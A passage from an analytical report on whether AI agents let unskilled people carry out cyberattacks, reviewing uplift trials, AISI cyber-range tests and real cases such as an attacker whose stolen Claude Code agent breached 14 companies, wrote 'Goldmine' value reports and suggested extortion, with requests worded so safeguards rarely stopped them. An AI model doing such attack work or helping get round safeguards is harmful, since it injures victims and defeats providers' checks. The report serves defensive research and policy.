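Booter attacks fell most when police disrupted something that many customers or sellers shared, such as a forum or a large supplier. If the same holds for hosted agents, tighter safeguards at a large provider should reduce misuse by novices there by more than they increase it elsewhere. But police could shut a booter completely, while an agent provider has to separate harmful requests from many legitimate ones.

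The evidence from the adverts suggests warning people when they first ask for an attack, before they have paid for anything or joined a community. Experiments with warnings elsewhere have had mixed results. Moneva and Leukfeldt cite studies in which warning banners on computer systems did not reduce the number of break-ins, though some banners shortened them. They also cite a study in which some warnings halved visits to a legally dubious pornography site. An agent provider could run a much better test than the police did by showing a warning to a random half of the accounts that ask for help flooding a website, then comparing how many in each group try again.

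The wording of a refusal may also matter. A teenager who reads a refusal citing a usage policy learns that the company objects, but not that the act is a crime. The same experiment could compare a standard refusal with one that names the offence and suggests a legal alternative, such as practising on a system built for that purpose.

Providers should also expect people who cannot use one agent to look for another. They may turn to a competitor, a reseller or an open-weight model, and the history of booter seizures suggests that this could take only weeks. A provider that counted only requests on its own service could easily miss the shift. After December 2022, visits to the seized booters stayed low, and only separate counts of attacks showed that the harm had returned.

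## How much skill an operator still needs: the experiments

Booter customers needed almost no skill because a supplier did the difficult work. An agent's operator usually has no such supplier and has to make up for whatever the agent cannot do. Since 2025, researchers have tried to measure how much skill that takes. They gave novices attack exercises with and without AI, and they let agents attempt exercises with hardly any human help. Most novices using the chatbots of 2025 still failed at anything difficult. By April 2026, an agent could finish exercises that nearly all of those novices had failed.

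Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) describes a widening gap between what people know and what they can do. In 1998, members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. The claim was partly bravado, but any truth in it depended on their expertise. Script kiddies later gained some of the ability without the expertise. The essay also argues that long training instils a moral code, which is why murderous doctors are rare, and that people who skip the training don't acquire the code. It offers no data for this, but the argument is a reason to ask who gains an ability as well as how many people do.

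### What an attacker has to be able to do

Skill is a bundle of separate abilities, and an AI model can supply some without the others. An attack for profit takes at least seven:

- knowing what is possible, for example that a program nobody has updated may have a published weakness
- planning, which means choosing the steps and their order
- writing tools, or adapting other people's tools to the target
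- fixing failures when a step does not work
- judging results, including noticing when an apparent success is false
- staying undetected, both during the attack and when police investigate it
- turning access into money

Booter customers could skip almost everything on the list, but ransomware affiliates rented only the tools and had to do the rest themselves. Many LockBit affiliates apparently never received a ransom, which suggests that the rest was hard.

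An operator who means no harm also needs the first five abilities. Someone who asks an agent to reorganise a company's payroll file has to know what can go wrong and recognise a wrong total.

### Novices with a chatbot

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that the research organisation RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people had eight hours to attempt security challenges. Half could consult AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI. The models served as chatbots, so participants had to carry out each step themselves.

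The challenges formed three attack chains, each a series of tasks that make up a complete attack. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

Most of the differences in completion were not statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly have produced them. In an invented example, 12 of 40 novices finish without AI and 19 of 40 finish with it, a difference of seven people, or 17.5 percentage points. If AI had no effect, random assignment would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Researchers usually want that figure to be below one in twenty before they call a result significant. These data would fit a true effect anywhere from a 3.5-point drop in the completion rate to a 38.5-point rise.

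The trial's nonsignificant result is therefore consistent with either a large benefit for novices or none. The difference between 18 points and 5 is more uncertain than either number alone. The harder chains provide even less evidence about uplift, the improvement that comes from having AI. Nearly everyone scored zero on them, so the trial could not detect help that fell short of a finished attack.

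Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI gave people some basic knowledge and the motivation to continue but did not help them as much on every later task. In the formula for expected harm, this would mainly increase the number of people who make a serious attempt. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. That result was not significant either, and it leaves out everyone who gave up.

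A case study from Austria fits the idea of onboarding. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one undergraduate who had about six years of experience running computer systems but had never tried hacking. The student used an agent designed for security testing and reported that it made starting easier by providing an overview and a structure. Because the student was also one of the paper's two authors, the study can suggest how an agent helps a beginner but can't establish how much it helps.

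### Smaller tasks, clearer gains

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues chose eight tasks that an unskilled attacker might realistically try. Experts divided each task into steps and checked that the steps were feasible. 38 novices made 101 attempts, some with code generated by AI models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. Counting completed steps can show partial progress, which RAND's completion rates could not.

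Novices with AI-generated code got 0.88 steps further on average than novices without it. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fits the data reasonably well, was 0.16 to 1.71 steps. It excludes zero, so the difference is statistically significant. The group with code also completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks.

A second analysis gave a weaker result. Che and colleagues calculated an effect for each of the eight tasks and pooled them in a meta-analysis. They estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen participant with code would do better than a randomly chosen participant without it. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, which includes the 50% that would mean no difference, so the result was not significant. The researchers think this is probably because eight tasks are few for a meta-analysis. Both analyses favored participants with code, but the size of the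 benefit remains uncertain.

Weaker performers gained the most. Among people who completed tasks in both conditions, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this gain could be luck, because people who do unusually badly on one set of tasks tend to do better on the next.

The study mostly concerns writing tools. If participants worked from the experts' list of steps, the experts had already done much of the planning for them. Completing an extra step also matters far less if three more remain than if it finishes the attack.

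### Where novices got stuck

Logs from a live capture-the-flag competition show what novices did with a chatbot when a problem was too hard for them. In these competitions, players attack deliberately vulnerable systems or solve security puzzles to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, which they submit for points. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 players in a 24-hour university event with 17 new challenges. The researchers gave the players a chat assistant based on Anthropic's Claude models and analysed 2,299 messages.

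Most players said before the event that they preferred to understand a command before running it, but during the event they typically ran commands immediately. The median time between the assistant's suggestion and the player's message with the result was 23 seconds, and players rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the logs and concluded that players were acting as an interface between the AI and the computer.

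Novices also often failed to pass on important details at the start, then kept refining an approach that could not work. The reviewer called these dead ends "rabbit holes". Other players repeatedly asked for the entire solution, hoping for a better answer. Tang and colleagues call this "answer shopping". It succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 27% for inexperienced AI users overall.

Players with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of their tasks. The researchers measured that experience by how many security challenges a player had already solved with AI, so the figure partly reflects security ability. But experience with AI could make up for some missing security knowledge. Among players who knew little about security but had used AI for such problems before, 64% reached a medium or high score. Among players with neither kind of experience, 85% solved at most one challenge.

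One player with no security experience came second among the complete beginners by asking the assistant to explain things and using each answer in the next request. The player said afterwards that the main difficulty had been not knowing what to ask.

Novices with an agent can still get stuck. SecurityBrief US's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day competition, run by the security training company Hack The Box, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. AI helped some weak teams solve more challenges, but the lower-performing teams with agents were 12.5% slower than similar teams without them and often got stuck in unproductive loops. Elite teams with agents were much faster. The organisers did not assign agents at random, so other differences between the teams may explain part of these results.

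### The same models without the novice

Tang and colleagues also ran autonomous agents on the same 17 challenges, using the same three Claude models the players had. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours in total and cost roughly $95. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would have placed third with the same model.

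An agent carries out steps that a chatbot leaves to the user. For example, a chatbot might suggest a command that needs a program the novice has not installed. The novice then has to install it, run the command, find the line that matters in a long error message and copy it into the chat. An agent does all of this itself, so the model no longer depends on the novice to pass on details they might forget.

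An agent still needs a capable model. When the researchers replaced the winning agent's model with an older, weaker one, the agent's score fell from 4,900 to 1,100. Some agents also pursued wrong approaches for a long time, much as the novices had. Each agent got up to three attempts per challenge, with a spending limit on each.

### RAND's retest with an agent

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, RAND's Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) tried RAND's earlier challenges with Claude Code, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, including those that almost no participant had finished in eight hours. Model usage for all the challenges cost less than $20 in total. The prompts were simple and contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person intervened only to get round processes that had stopped responding.

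| | Trial | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Chatbots using models from 2025 | Claude Code with Sonnet and Opus 4.6 |
| Who carried out the steps | The participant | The agent |
| Operators | 157 recruited participants | The researchers |
| Comparison group without AI | Yes | No |
| Time | Eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody finished | All solved |

The retest is strong evidence about the agent's abilities. The agent did nearly all of the work, whereas in the earlier trial people had to supply some of the planning, do most of the repairs and run every tool. Sperisen and colleagues point out that Claude Code can, on request, write and run the attack code that script kiddies used to get from others.

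The RAND study is weaker evidence about novices than the trial, because RAND recruited no novices and assigned nobody to a comparison group. The researchers knew that the challenges had solutions, and they could recognise when a process had stopped responding. A beginner might have waited for hours or closed the program. The models had also improved since the trial, so the change from chatbot to agent cannot explain all of the better results. Separating the two causes would require an experiment that gave the same new model to two random groups of novices, as a chatbot in one and as an agent in the other.

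At least one run also had a head start, because the model found and used progress that a different model had left behind on the target. This saved time and money, which makes the low cost a little less impressive as a test result. The head start also suggests a practical danger, because an organisation that cleans up only part of a break-in may leave a shortcut for the next attacker's agent.

The trial's chatbots were already out of date when RAND published the results in May 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do, with 80% reliability, security tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks tested, which take an expert up to 12 hours. The newer models can clearly handle longer tasks, but how long is uncertain because only six tasks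 would take an expert eight hours or more, and many of the expert times are estimates.

### A hardened network and a single objective

Capture-the-flag challenges contain a weakness planted for players to find. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as AISI's hardest simulated network to date. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

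In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) reports that the agents received only an objective, which was to obtain a scrambled copy of the administrator's password for the research department's systems. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

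Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with a median cost of $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A novice attacker, as Clymer and colleagues define the term, has up to $30,000, enough for more than 170 median runs with GPT-6.2 Astra.

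However, a novice could not have gotten this result just by buying access to the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against misuse in hacking. The network's machines ran automated security software, but nobody monitored the network or responded to the intrusion. A router setup error also gave the agents more access than AISI intended. They could forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, which let them reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.

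The network was also smaller than a typical company's and had no cloud services, real employees or forgotten old systems. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in password protections because it did not work well in the simulation. Some of these differences helped the agents, but others may have made the test harder than attacking a real network, since attackers often get in through forgotten old systems or employees who click on malicious links.

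Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The test is still relevant to that question because no one guided the agents once they started. But experts had prepared the attacking computer and chosen a precise objective. A novice may want "the company's secrets" without knowing that one administrator's password would give access to the research systems. Stating a good objective requires some knowledge of what is possible, although an operator could ask the same model to suggest one.

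### Knowing when the job is done

In nearly all these exercises, players can easily judge the result because the scoreboard shows whether a flag is correct. They also know that a solution exists, so they have reason to keep trying. Operators doing real tasks seldom have such clear feedback or know in advance that the task can be done.

Ordinary use of agents gives a better idea of how much an operator's judgement matters. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run.

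An automated classifier rated how much each person seemed to know about the task and whether the session succeeded. The table compares sessions on similar work.

| Outcome | Novices | More knowledgeable users |
|---|---|---|
| Success with firm evidence, such as passing tests | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Sessions in trouble: abandoned with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

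When a session ran into trouble, novices reached a verified success 4% of the time and experts 15% of the time. So fixing failures was still partly the operator's job, even though the agent could read its own error messages.

Knowledge of the subject helped most. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never programmed in Python but can state exactly which rules a script must follow and notices when it mishandles an unusual case. In sessions that produced code, people outside software jobs reached verified success 29% of the time, close to the 34% for people in them. Most of the benefit came from moving beyond novice level, and experts did only slightly better than people with working knowledge.

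These figures could exaggerate the gap in verified success. A model rated both the person's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, and experts may leave more evidence of success because they ask for tests. The gap in partial success, which does not require such evidence, is proportionally smaller but still present.

If the pattern holds for attacks, poor judgement does little to hold a novice back when the goal is easy to check, but it matters more when the novice has to decide which stolen files are valuable.

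### When someone defends the network

The tests that agents passed had no live defenders, which is their largest omission. A security team can close a stolen account, disconnect a machine or change passwords during an attack. The attacker then has to notice the change and adapt before losing access altogether.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an attacking agent on the same simulated networks with and without defending agents. The attacker achieved between 41% and 100% of its goals without defenders, depending on the network, and between 0% and 55% in the scenarios with them. On two networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30, it captured every flag without defenders and none against the researchers' most effective defence. On a simulated military network, it compromised 16 machines without defenders and none with them.

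A company network was harder to protect. With a defending agent present, the attacker advanced at a third of the speed and compromised 45% fewer machines, but it still got in. A smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger one, but this didn't help because it then failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker compromised 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defence.

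These results probably overstate how well the defenders would do in practice. In one of the strategies, a single agent had full control of every machine, which few real security teams would allow. Tests on the networks with 6 and 30 machines ended after an hour, so a patient attacker might have achieved more. The main researchers also work for a company that develops the smaller defending model. Still, the experiment shows that success on an undefended network does not reliably predict success on a defended one.

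The tests without live defenders can still be relevant to low-skill attackers, who have often targeted homes and schools. A household has no security team, and many schools have nobody watching the network at night. Such a test may be fairly realistic for these victims, but it is much less realistic for a bank.

### Hiding and getting paid

A player in a capture-the-flag event loses no points for triggering an alarm, and an agent in Zero Energy could experiment for 15 hours without anyone reacting. In a real company, hours of failed attempts would probably leave many log entries. A skilled intruder leaves fewer, partly by knowing which actions are unusual on that network. The experiments on defended networks tested the ability to avoid detection indirectly, since an attacker could lose access if the defender noticed it, but no experiment compared how well novices and experts avoid detection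 when both use an agent.

Participants in a trial don't need to hide their identities, but a real attacker also has to avoid the police. Real attacks leave payment records, account details and internet addresses, and a novice has to know that these traces exist before asking an agent to deal with them. Booter customers generally did not try to hide theirs. An agent that makes break-ins easier could therefore produce more attackers who succeed and are then caught, but catching them afterwards would do little to help their victims.

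The experiments also stopped at goals such as obtaining a flag or an administrator's password, so nobody had to make money from the attack. A real extortionist has to find data that the victim cares about, make a credible threat, negotiate and collect the payment without revealing their identity. An agent can draft the messages and sort the files, but the victim may still refuse, stall or call the police.

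## What unskilled attackers have done with agents

Outside the experiments, some attackers have left their agents' logs where other people could read them, so researchers can see what an attacker asked for, what the agent did and sometimes how the attack ended. People with modest skills have used AI to break into many organisations, mostly poorly protected ones, but there is much less evidence that they made money.

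### Fourteen companies and a stolen agent

The most detailed case was discovered when a server's owner found an intruder using it to attack other companies. Before cleaning the machine, the owner downloaded the intruder's working folder, which ended up with the security researchers at OALABS. According to OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, the folder contained two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The attacker did most of the work with Claude Code.

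Both agents had run on the server, so their logs were there too, including the attacker's prompts, the tools the agents used and the models' reasoning. OALABS recovered more than 1,000 sessions. The logs and other files documented breaches of at least 14 companies.

The attacker stole this copy of Claude Code from a software developer who had used it on a rented server for website design and other harmless projects. He broke into the server on 2 February 2026 and two weeks later copied its entire contents, including the agent, to another machine. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that the folder holding this copy also held other stolen copies of Claude, so taking over other people's agents was probably routine for him. If a provider had checked the account holder's identity, it might have checked the developer's instead of the attacker's.

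His instructions were often as short as "recon this", a request to find out what systems a target had and where they might be weak. The agent researched the target, identified possible weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, confirmed its access, and collected data and passwords. It therefore supplied the tools, most of the planning and much of the checking that an attack for profit requires. The attacker's main contribution was to describe the work in a way that the safeguards rarely stopped.

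After each successful break-in, the agent wrote a report estimating the dollar value of the stolen data. One report, titled "Goldmine", ranked the victims by value. The attacker also obtained suggestions for making money, including extortion and selling the data. Nothing in the logs confirms that he made any money, though he could have been paid without the agent's involvement.

He also hid his identity poorly. He once asked Claude to help edit his CV, which contained his full name, location, education and LinkedIn profile. Editing a CV is an ordinary request, so the agent had no obvious reason to warn him that the logs would keep these details, and he needed to know that himself. Later, while investigating a possible break-in of one of his own machines, he confirmed his home internet address to the agent. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa.

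OALABS inferred that he lacked skill largely from his vague prompts, but these are weaker evidence than they seem, because experienced criminals also delegate to agents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an established extortion group, who also gave agents general goals and often did not understand the systems they were attacking. A vague prompt therefore doesn't show whether its writer could have done the work unaided.

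### More than 600 firewalls, and the targets that held

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a post by Amazon's cloud computing business, describes a larger campaign in which the attacker used AI less capably. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. These devices control traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. Amazon thinks the attacker was one person or a small group motivated by money, and rates their technical ability without AI as low to medium.

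The firewalls' owners had left the management pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second login step, so the attacker did not need a flaw in the firewalls themselves. The firewalls' settings contained more passwords and a map of the network behind them, which helped the attacker get further in. At several organisations, the attacker obtained the complete database of login details. The attacker also targeted backup servers. Ransomware groups do this so that victims cannot restore their data, but Amazon does not report that any ransomware followed.

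Better-maintained systems usually kept the attacker out. The attacker's notes record repeated failures against targets that had installed updates, closed the connections the attack needed or were running a version without the weakness. The notes on one confirmed victim described its most important systems as "well-protected". According to Amazon, the attacker could not repair attack code that failed or think of another approach, and moved on to easier targets.

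The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write programs and attack plans with time estimates and expected success rates. They once submitted a full map of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked how to reach the remaining machines. The AI's commands were technically accurate, but the attacker struggled whenever conditions differed from the plan. RAND's novices who used chatbots had a similar problem, because they also had to carry out the steps themselves.

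In the OALABS case, by contrast, the agent wrote custom attack code and ran it against the target. The two campaigns happened around the same time, so an agent's ability to act on its own results may explain part of the difference. But the targets also differed, and nobody has compared how often the two attackers failed.

The figure of 600 counts devices, and some organisations owned several of them. Amazon doesn't say how many firewalls the attacker tried. AI greatly increased the number of attempts, which is one term in the formula for expected harm, but the chance that each attempt succeeded still depended heavily on the victim's defences. A second login step would have stopped the attacker from getting in with a guessed password alone.

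### One attacker before and after agents

A police case in Seoul allows a rough comparison of the same attacker with and without agents. The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) reports that a group of seven allegedly broke into more than 90 organisations between September 2025 and October 2026 and took 8.2 million personal and internal records. The victims included hospitals and private academies, and the group demanded a total of 360 million won from 38 of the organisations.

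*南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (何, 2026) reports that the alleged leader, a 32-year-old man, first used ordinary software that scans websites for weaknesses. At the end of August 2026, he added an AI coding agent and Artex, a system that automatically carries out simulated break-ins. He allegedly broke into 60 companies over the next 44 days.

If the total was about 90, he had broken into roughly 30 organisations in the year before that, or two or three a month. With agents he broke into about 40 a month, some 16 times as many. The effect of the agents could be smaller than this, because he may also have turned to easier targets and police may have better records of the recent break-ins. Still, the increase is large, and Seoul police said that an attack on this scale used to take a hacking group.

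He was not a novice, though. According to 何, he worked at a security company from 2019 to 2022, where he carried out simulated attacks. He had studied arts and physical education, had no formal training in computing and told investigators that he had learned from YouTube videos and blogs. Given his work experience, the case is evidence that agents make an experienced attacker much faster, but not that they turn a beginner into one.

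The attackers' skill is even less certain in other large attacks. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reports breaches at seven or more financial institutions that exposed the data of at least 68,000 people. President Lee Jae Myung said that people could now use AI to hack "even without specialized skills". By then, the authorities had found 33 internet addresses behind the attacks, but these are not evidence of how skilled the attackers were.

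Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who spent a few thousand dollars and broke into the websites of more than 100 companies over a couple of weeks, while a security researcher watched. A novice could afford that, but experts can run cheap attacks too, so the low cost doesn't show that the hacker was unskilled.

### Teenagers with ChatGPT

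The best-documented attack by a minor using AI took place in Japan. Jiji Press' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service* reports that Tokyo police arrested a 15-year-old on suspicion of cancelling 46,812 accounts on Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service. He allegedly did this in less than four hours on 4 November 2025, using a program he had created with ChatGPT. He got around the company's blocks by changing his internet address about 30 times.

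Antoniuk reports in *Japanese teen arrested over cyberattack that disrupted anime streaming service* that the company suspended the service for more than a month while it repaired its systems and refunded subscribers. Investigators identified the boy from communication records. He admitted the allegations and told them that he had no grudge against the company and enjoyed analysing network traffic.

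He had started learning to program in about the fourth grade, and he found the weakness himself by studying the data that the service sent and received. ChatGPT helped him write a program that exploited it to cancel about 200 accounts a minute. Given his experience, he might have written the program alone, so it is unclear how much ChatGPT contributed. He has more in common with the 15-year-old who wrote Titanium Stresser than with the teenagers who rented attacks from it.

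In an earlier case, Tokyo police arrested three students aged 14 to 16 on suspicion of using ChatGPT to steal more than 1,000 mobile phone lines and resell them, according to Automaton's *School students arrested in Japan for using ChatGPT* (2025). Both cases involved a chatbot, so they are weak evidence of what a teenager with no programming experience could do with an agent.

### What attackers' prompts reveal about skill

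Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network equipment company Cisco, studied prompt logs and other files from attackers of varying ability who used Claude Code, Codex and similar tools. It concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. Novices could build malicious software that technically worked but had trouble improving it. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* reports that they struggled to get beyond creating the tools for an attack.

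The table gives four of the cases. The descriptions of skill are Talos's own assessments.

| Operator | What worked | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Little understanding of programming | Denial-of-service software, and apparent control of nearly 2,000 Android televisions | Fixing faults without help from a model that increasingly objected |
| Novice-to-intermediate programmer, intermediate attacker | Collecting data from 54 targets, from a list of 9,180 systems | Unreliable code, with some features that did not do what they were supposed to |
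| Junior-to-intermediate security tester | A reusable program for guessing passwords | About 1.9 million guesses without a successful login |
| Experienced bulk emailer, novice-to-intermediate programmer | A mailing system for tens of millions of contact records | Messages kept failing an authentication check, and Gmail began limiting them |

The first operator was trying to build the sort of attack network that a booter customer would have rented. An agent can evidently help someone with little programming knowledge get part of the way from renting such a network to running one. But running one takes constant maintenance, and this operator got stuck on it. Talos found no sign that the operator had started earning money from the network.

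The second operator succeeded against only about 0.6% of the systems on the list, but the list was long enough that this came to 54 targets. Low skill is less of an obstacle when attempts take little effort and the attacker will accept any victim. It is a much bigger obstacle for someone who wants to break into one particular company.

The third operator may have been doing some legitimate work, since the logs include signs of a security consultancy. The agent wrote the password program, ran it in the background and monitored its progress. When the program found nothing, the operator asked for larger batches and another username. Another beginner, apparently hoping to earn rewards for reporting security flaws, kept telling the model to "be creative" but gave it no direction. Talos expects such people to send companies many low-value reports and be unable to answer questions about them.

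Knowledge of a subject other than programming also helped. The bulk emailer gave instructions such as "u do it" and showed little interest in reading the code. But he understood email delivery well enough to notice when the statistics were implausible, and he made the AI investigate its own work. The accountant in Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions had the same advantage. The emailer's system was still unreliable, and the AI spent much of its time repairing problems its own earlier changes had caused.

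More sophisticated operators got much further. Talos describes a framework called Hephaestus, whose builders divided the work among more than a dozen specialised agents. It could run an operation without human help, from examining a target to securing lasting access. Over several months, its operators broke into a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia.

The clearest proof that an attacker earned money comes from a case in which AI's role is uncertain. A Turkish-speaking operator hijacked other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, with up to 582 connected at once, and received payments. He used AI to manage his servers, but Talos could not link the recovered AI conversations to the creation or use of the mining software.

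Talos's conclusion about skill is plausible, but its method is partly circular. The researchers had to infer each operator's ability from the files left behind, including the quality of the finished software. They rated the second operator's skill as low partly because the code was unreliable. If poor results lead to a low skill rating, skill and results will appear to match even when the operator's earlier ability made no difference. The prompts provide some separate evidence, such as the third operator's repeated questions about how to run programs that the AI had written.

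### Why a risk score can rise without skill

Anthropic comes close to the opposite conclusion, stating that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". One of its examples is a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The activist took about 140,000 records, some including people's political opinions, and broke into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw. The campaign ran for a month on stolen keys, which let the activist use AI models at other people's expense.

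The results were clearly sophisticated, but there is no measure of what the activist could do before using AI. Anthropic also acknowledges that the cases in its report "aren't typical misuse" and that it selected them because they were notable and novel.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the observed or potential impact.

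Technical skill was one component of the score, and a score always correlates to some extent with its own parts, so the researchers removed skill from the score before comparing the two. The correlation was 0.28, which means that differences in skill accounted statistically for about 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of different attack techniques a person used was about as weak a predictor, with a correlation of 0.27.

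The tasks people gave Claude were more informative. Most accounts used it for preparation, and 69% used it to develop malicious software or other tools. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

This need not contradict Talos, because the two studies measured different things. Guru and colleagues designed their score to show how concerning a case was, and they state that it does not predict whether an attack will succeed. Their score adds its parts, so someone who builds malicious software but never uses it can still score high. In the formula for expected harm, the chance of success is multiplied by the other factors, so an attack with no chance of success contributes nothing.

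Suppose each of the three parts of the score is worth up to ten points, and take these invented numbers. A novice who asks an agent to build ransomware gets five points for the threat they pose, nine for the model's contribution, because it does nearly all the work, and four for the potential impact. An expert who needs help with one difficult step gets eight, three and seven. Both score 18, although the expert is much more likely to complete the attack. A novice's dependence on the model can even raise the score, because the model's contribution counts toward it. Skill can therefore strongly affect results, as Talos found, but be only weakly related to the level of concern.

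The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues saw more people of low and medium skill using models during live attacks, which suggests that some of the increase was real, but they acknowledge that better detection may also have contributed. Better models could also have raised the scores, since a person who makes the same request a year later may get more help. The share could therefore have risen without attackers becoming more skilled, and the increase does not show that more of their attacks succeeded.

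### Whose attacks come to light

Most of the detailed evidence comes from attackers who made mistakes. The man in the OALABS case left his agents on someone else's server, and the attacker in Amazon's case stored plans and stolen data on a publicly accessible one. Axios reports that the people in Talos's study exposed their logs by accident. CloudSEK, a security company, investigated another operation after finding the attacker's home folder open to anyone on the internet. The folder contained well over 100,000 files, including agent transcripts and login details stolen from many victims.

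More careful attackers are therefore probably missing from this evidence. Many of them may also be more skilled. If so, the published cases understate what skilled people do with agents. But carelessness is not a reliable sign of low skill. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate exposed his server's address and several access keys while running a system that searched 1.8 million Android apps for secrets.

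The least successful novices are also missing from the known cases. Someone who spends an evening trying to break into a school's network and then gives up leaves little for a researcher to find or publish. Among unskilled attackers, the known cases probably overrepresent those who had some success. These cases prove that such attacks are possible, but they can't be used to estimate how often a novice succeeds.

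Studying accounts that a provider has banned avoids relying on leaked logs but introduces a different bias. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail about the malicious activity to classify it, which could hide the effect of skill. Suppose that 1,000 novices and 100 experts misuse a model, and that 50 people in each group do something serious. An expert is ten times as likely as a novice to do something serious. But if the provider examines only the serious cases, it sees 50 novices and 50 experts, and skill appears to make no difference. The real selection was less extreme, but it could still have lowered the correlation.

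A provider also sees only its own service. It has no record of what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers, and misuse of a stolen account appears under the owner's name. Police cases reveal people whom neither researchers nor providers noticed, but only if investigators identify them.

Providers could reduce some of these biases by randomly sampling all accounts that asked for help with a break-in, including those that gave up. This would bring in the failed attempts that published cases leave out. One group of reviewers would rate each person's skill from their first few prompts, and another would judge the outcome without seeing that rating, so a poor result wouldn't lower the skill rating. The reviewers would still often not know whether an attack had caused any damage, because the victim usually has that information.

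## Setting up an agent: which steps slow a novice and which protect one

The attacker in the OALABS case copied an agent that a developer had already set up, but most operators have to set up their own. Onboarding friction is the effort, cost, knowledge and checks needed to get an agent running. A compulsory password protects the operator, while a difficult installation only reduces the number of operators, and those who get through it are not necessarily safer.

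### What three kinds of agent require

An agent inside a chat product runs on the provider's computers, so the operator has nothing to install. Trend Micro compared OpenClaw with one of these, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. The ChatGPT agent needed the user's approval before sending an email and blocked bank transfers altogether. A coding agent such as Codex runs on the operator's own computer, within the sandbox described earlier. A self-hosted assistant such as OpenClaw runs on the operator's computer or a rented server, and the operator chooses the AI model, connects the chat apps and decides who can reach the assistant from outside.

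| | Chat product | Coding agent | Self-hosted assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | ChatGPT agent | Codex | OpenClaw |
| Technical steps | Sign in | Install a program, sign in, choose a project folder | Run an install command, connect an AI service, then add chat apps and other accounts |
| Payment | Provider account, often paid | Subscription or usage fees | A paid AI service, unless the model runs locally |
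| Starting limits | Approval for important actions, no bank transfers | No network access, usually one project folder | Full access for the agent, control panel reachable only from the same computer |
| Who keeps it secure | Mostly the provider | Provider and operator | Mostly the operator |

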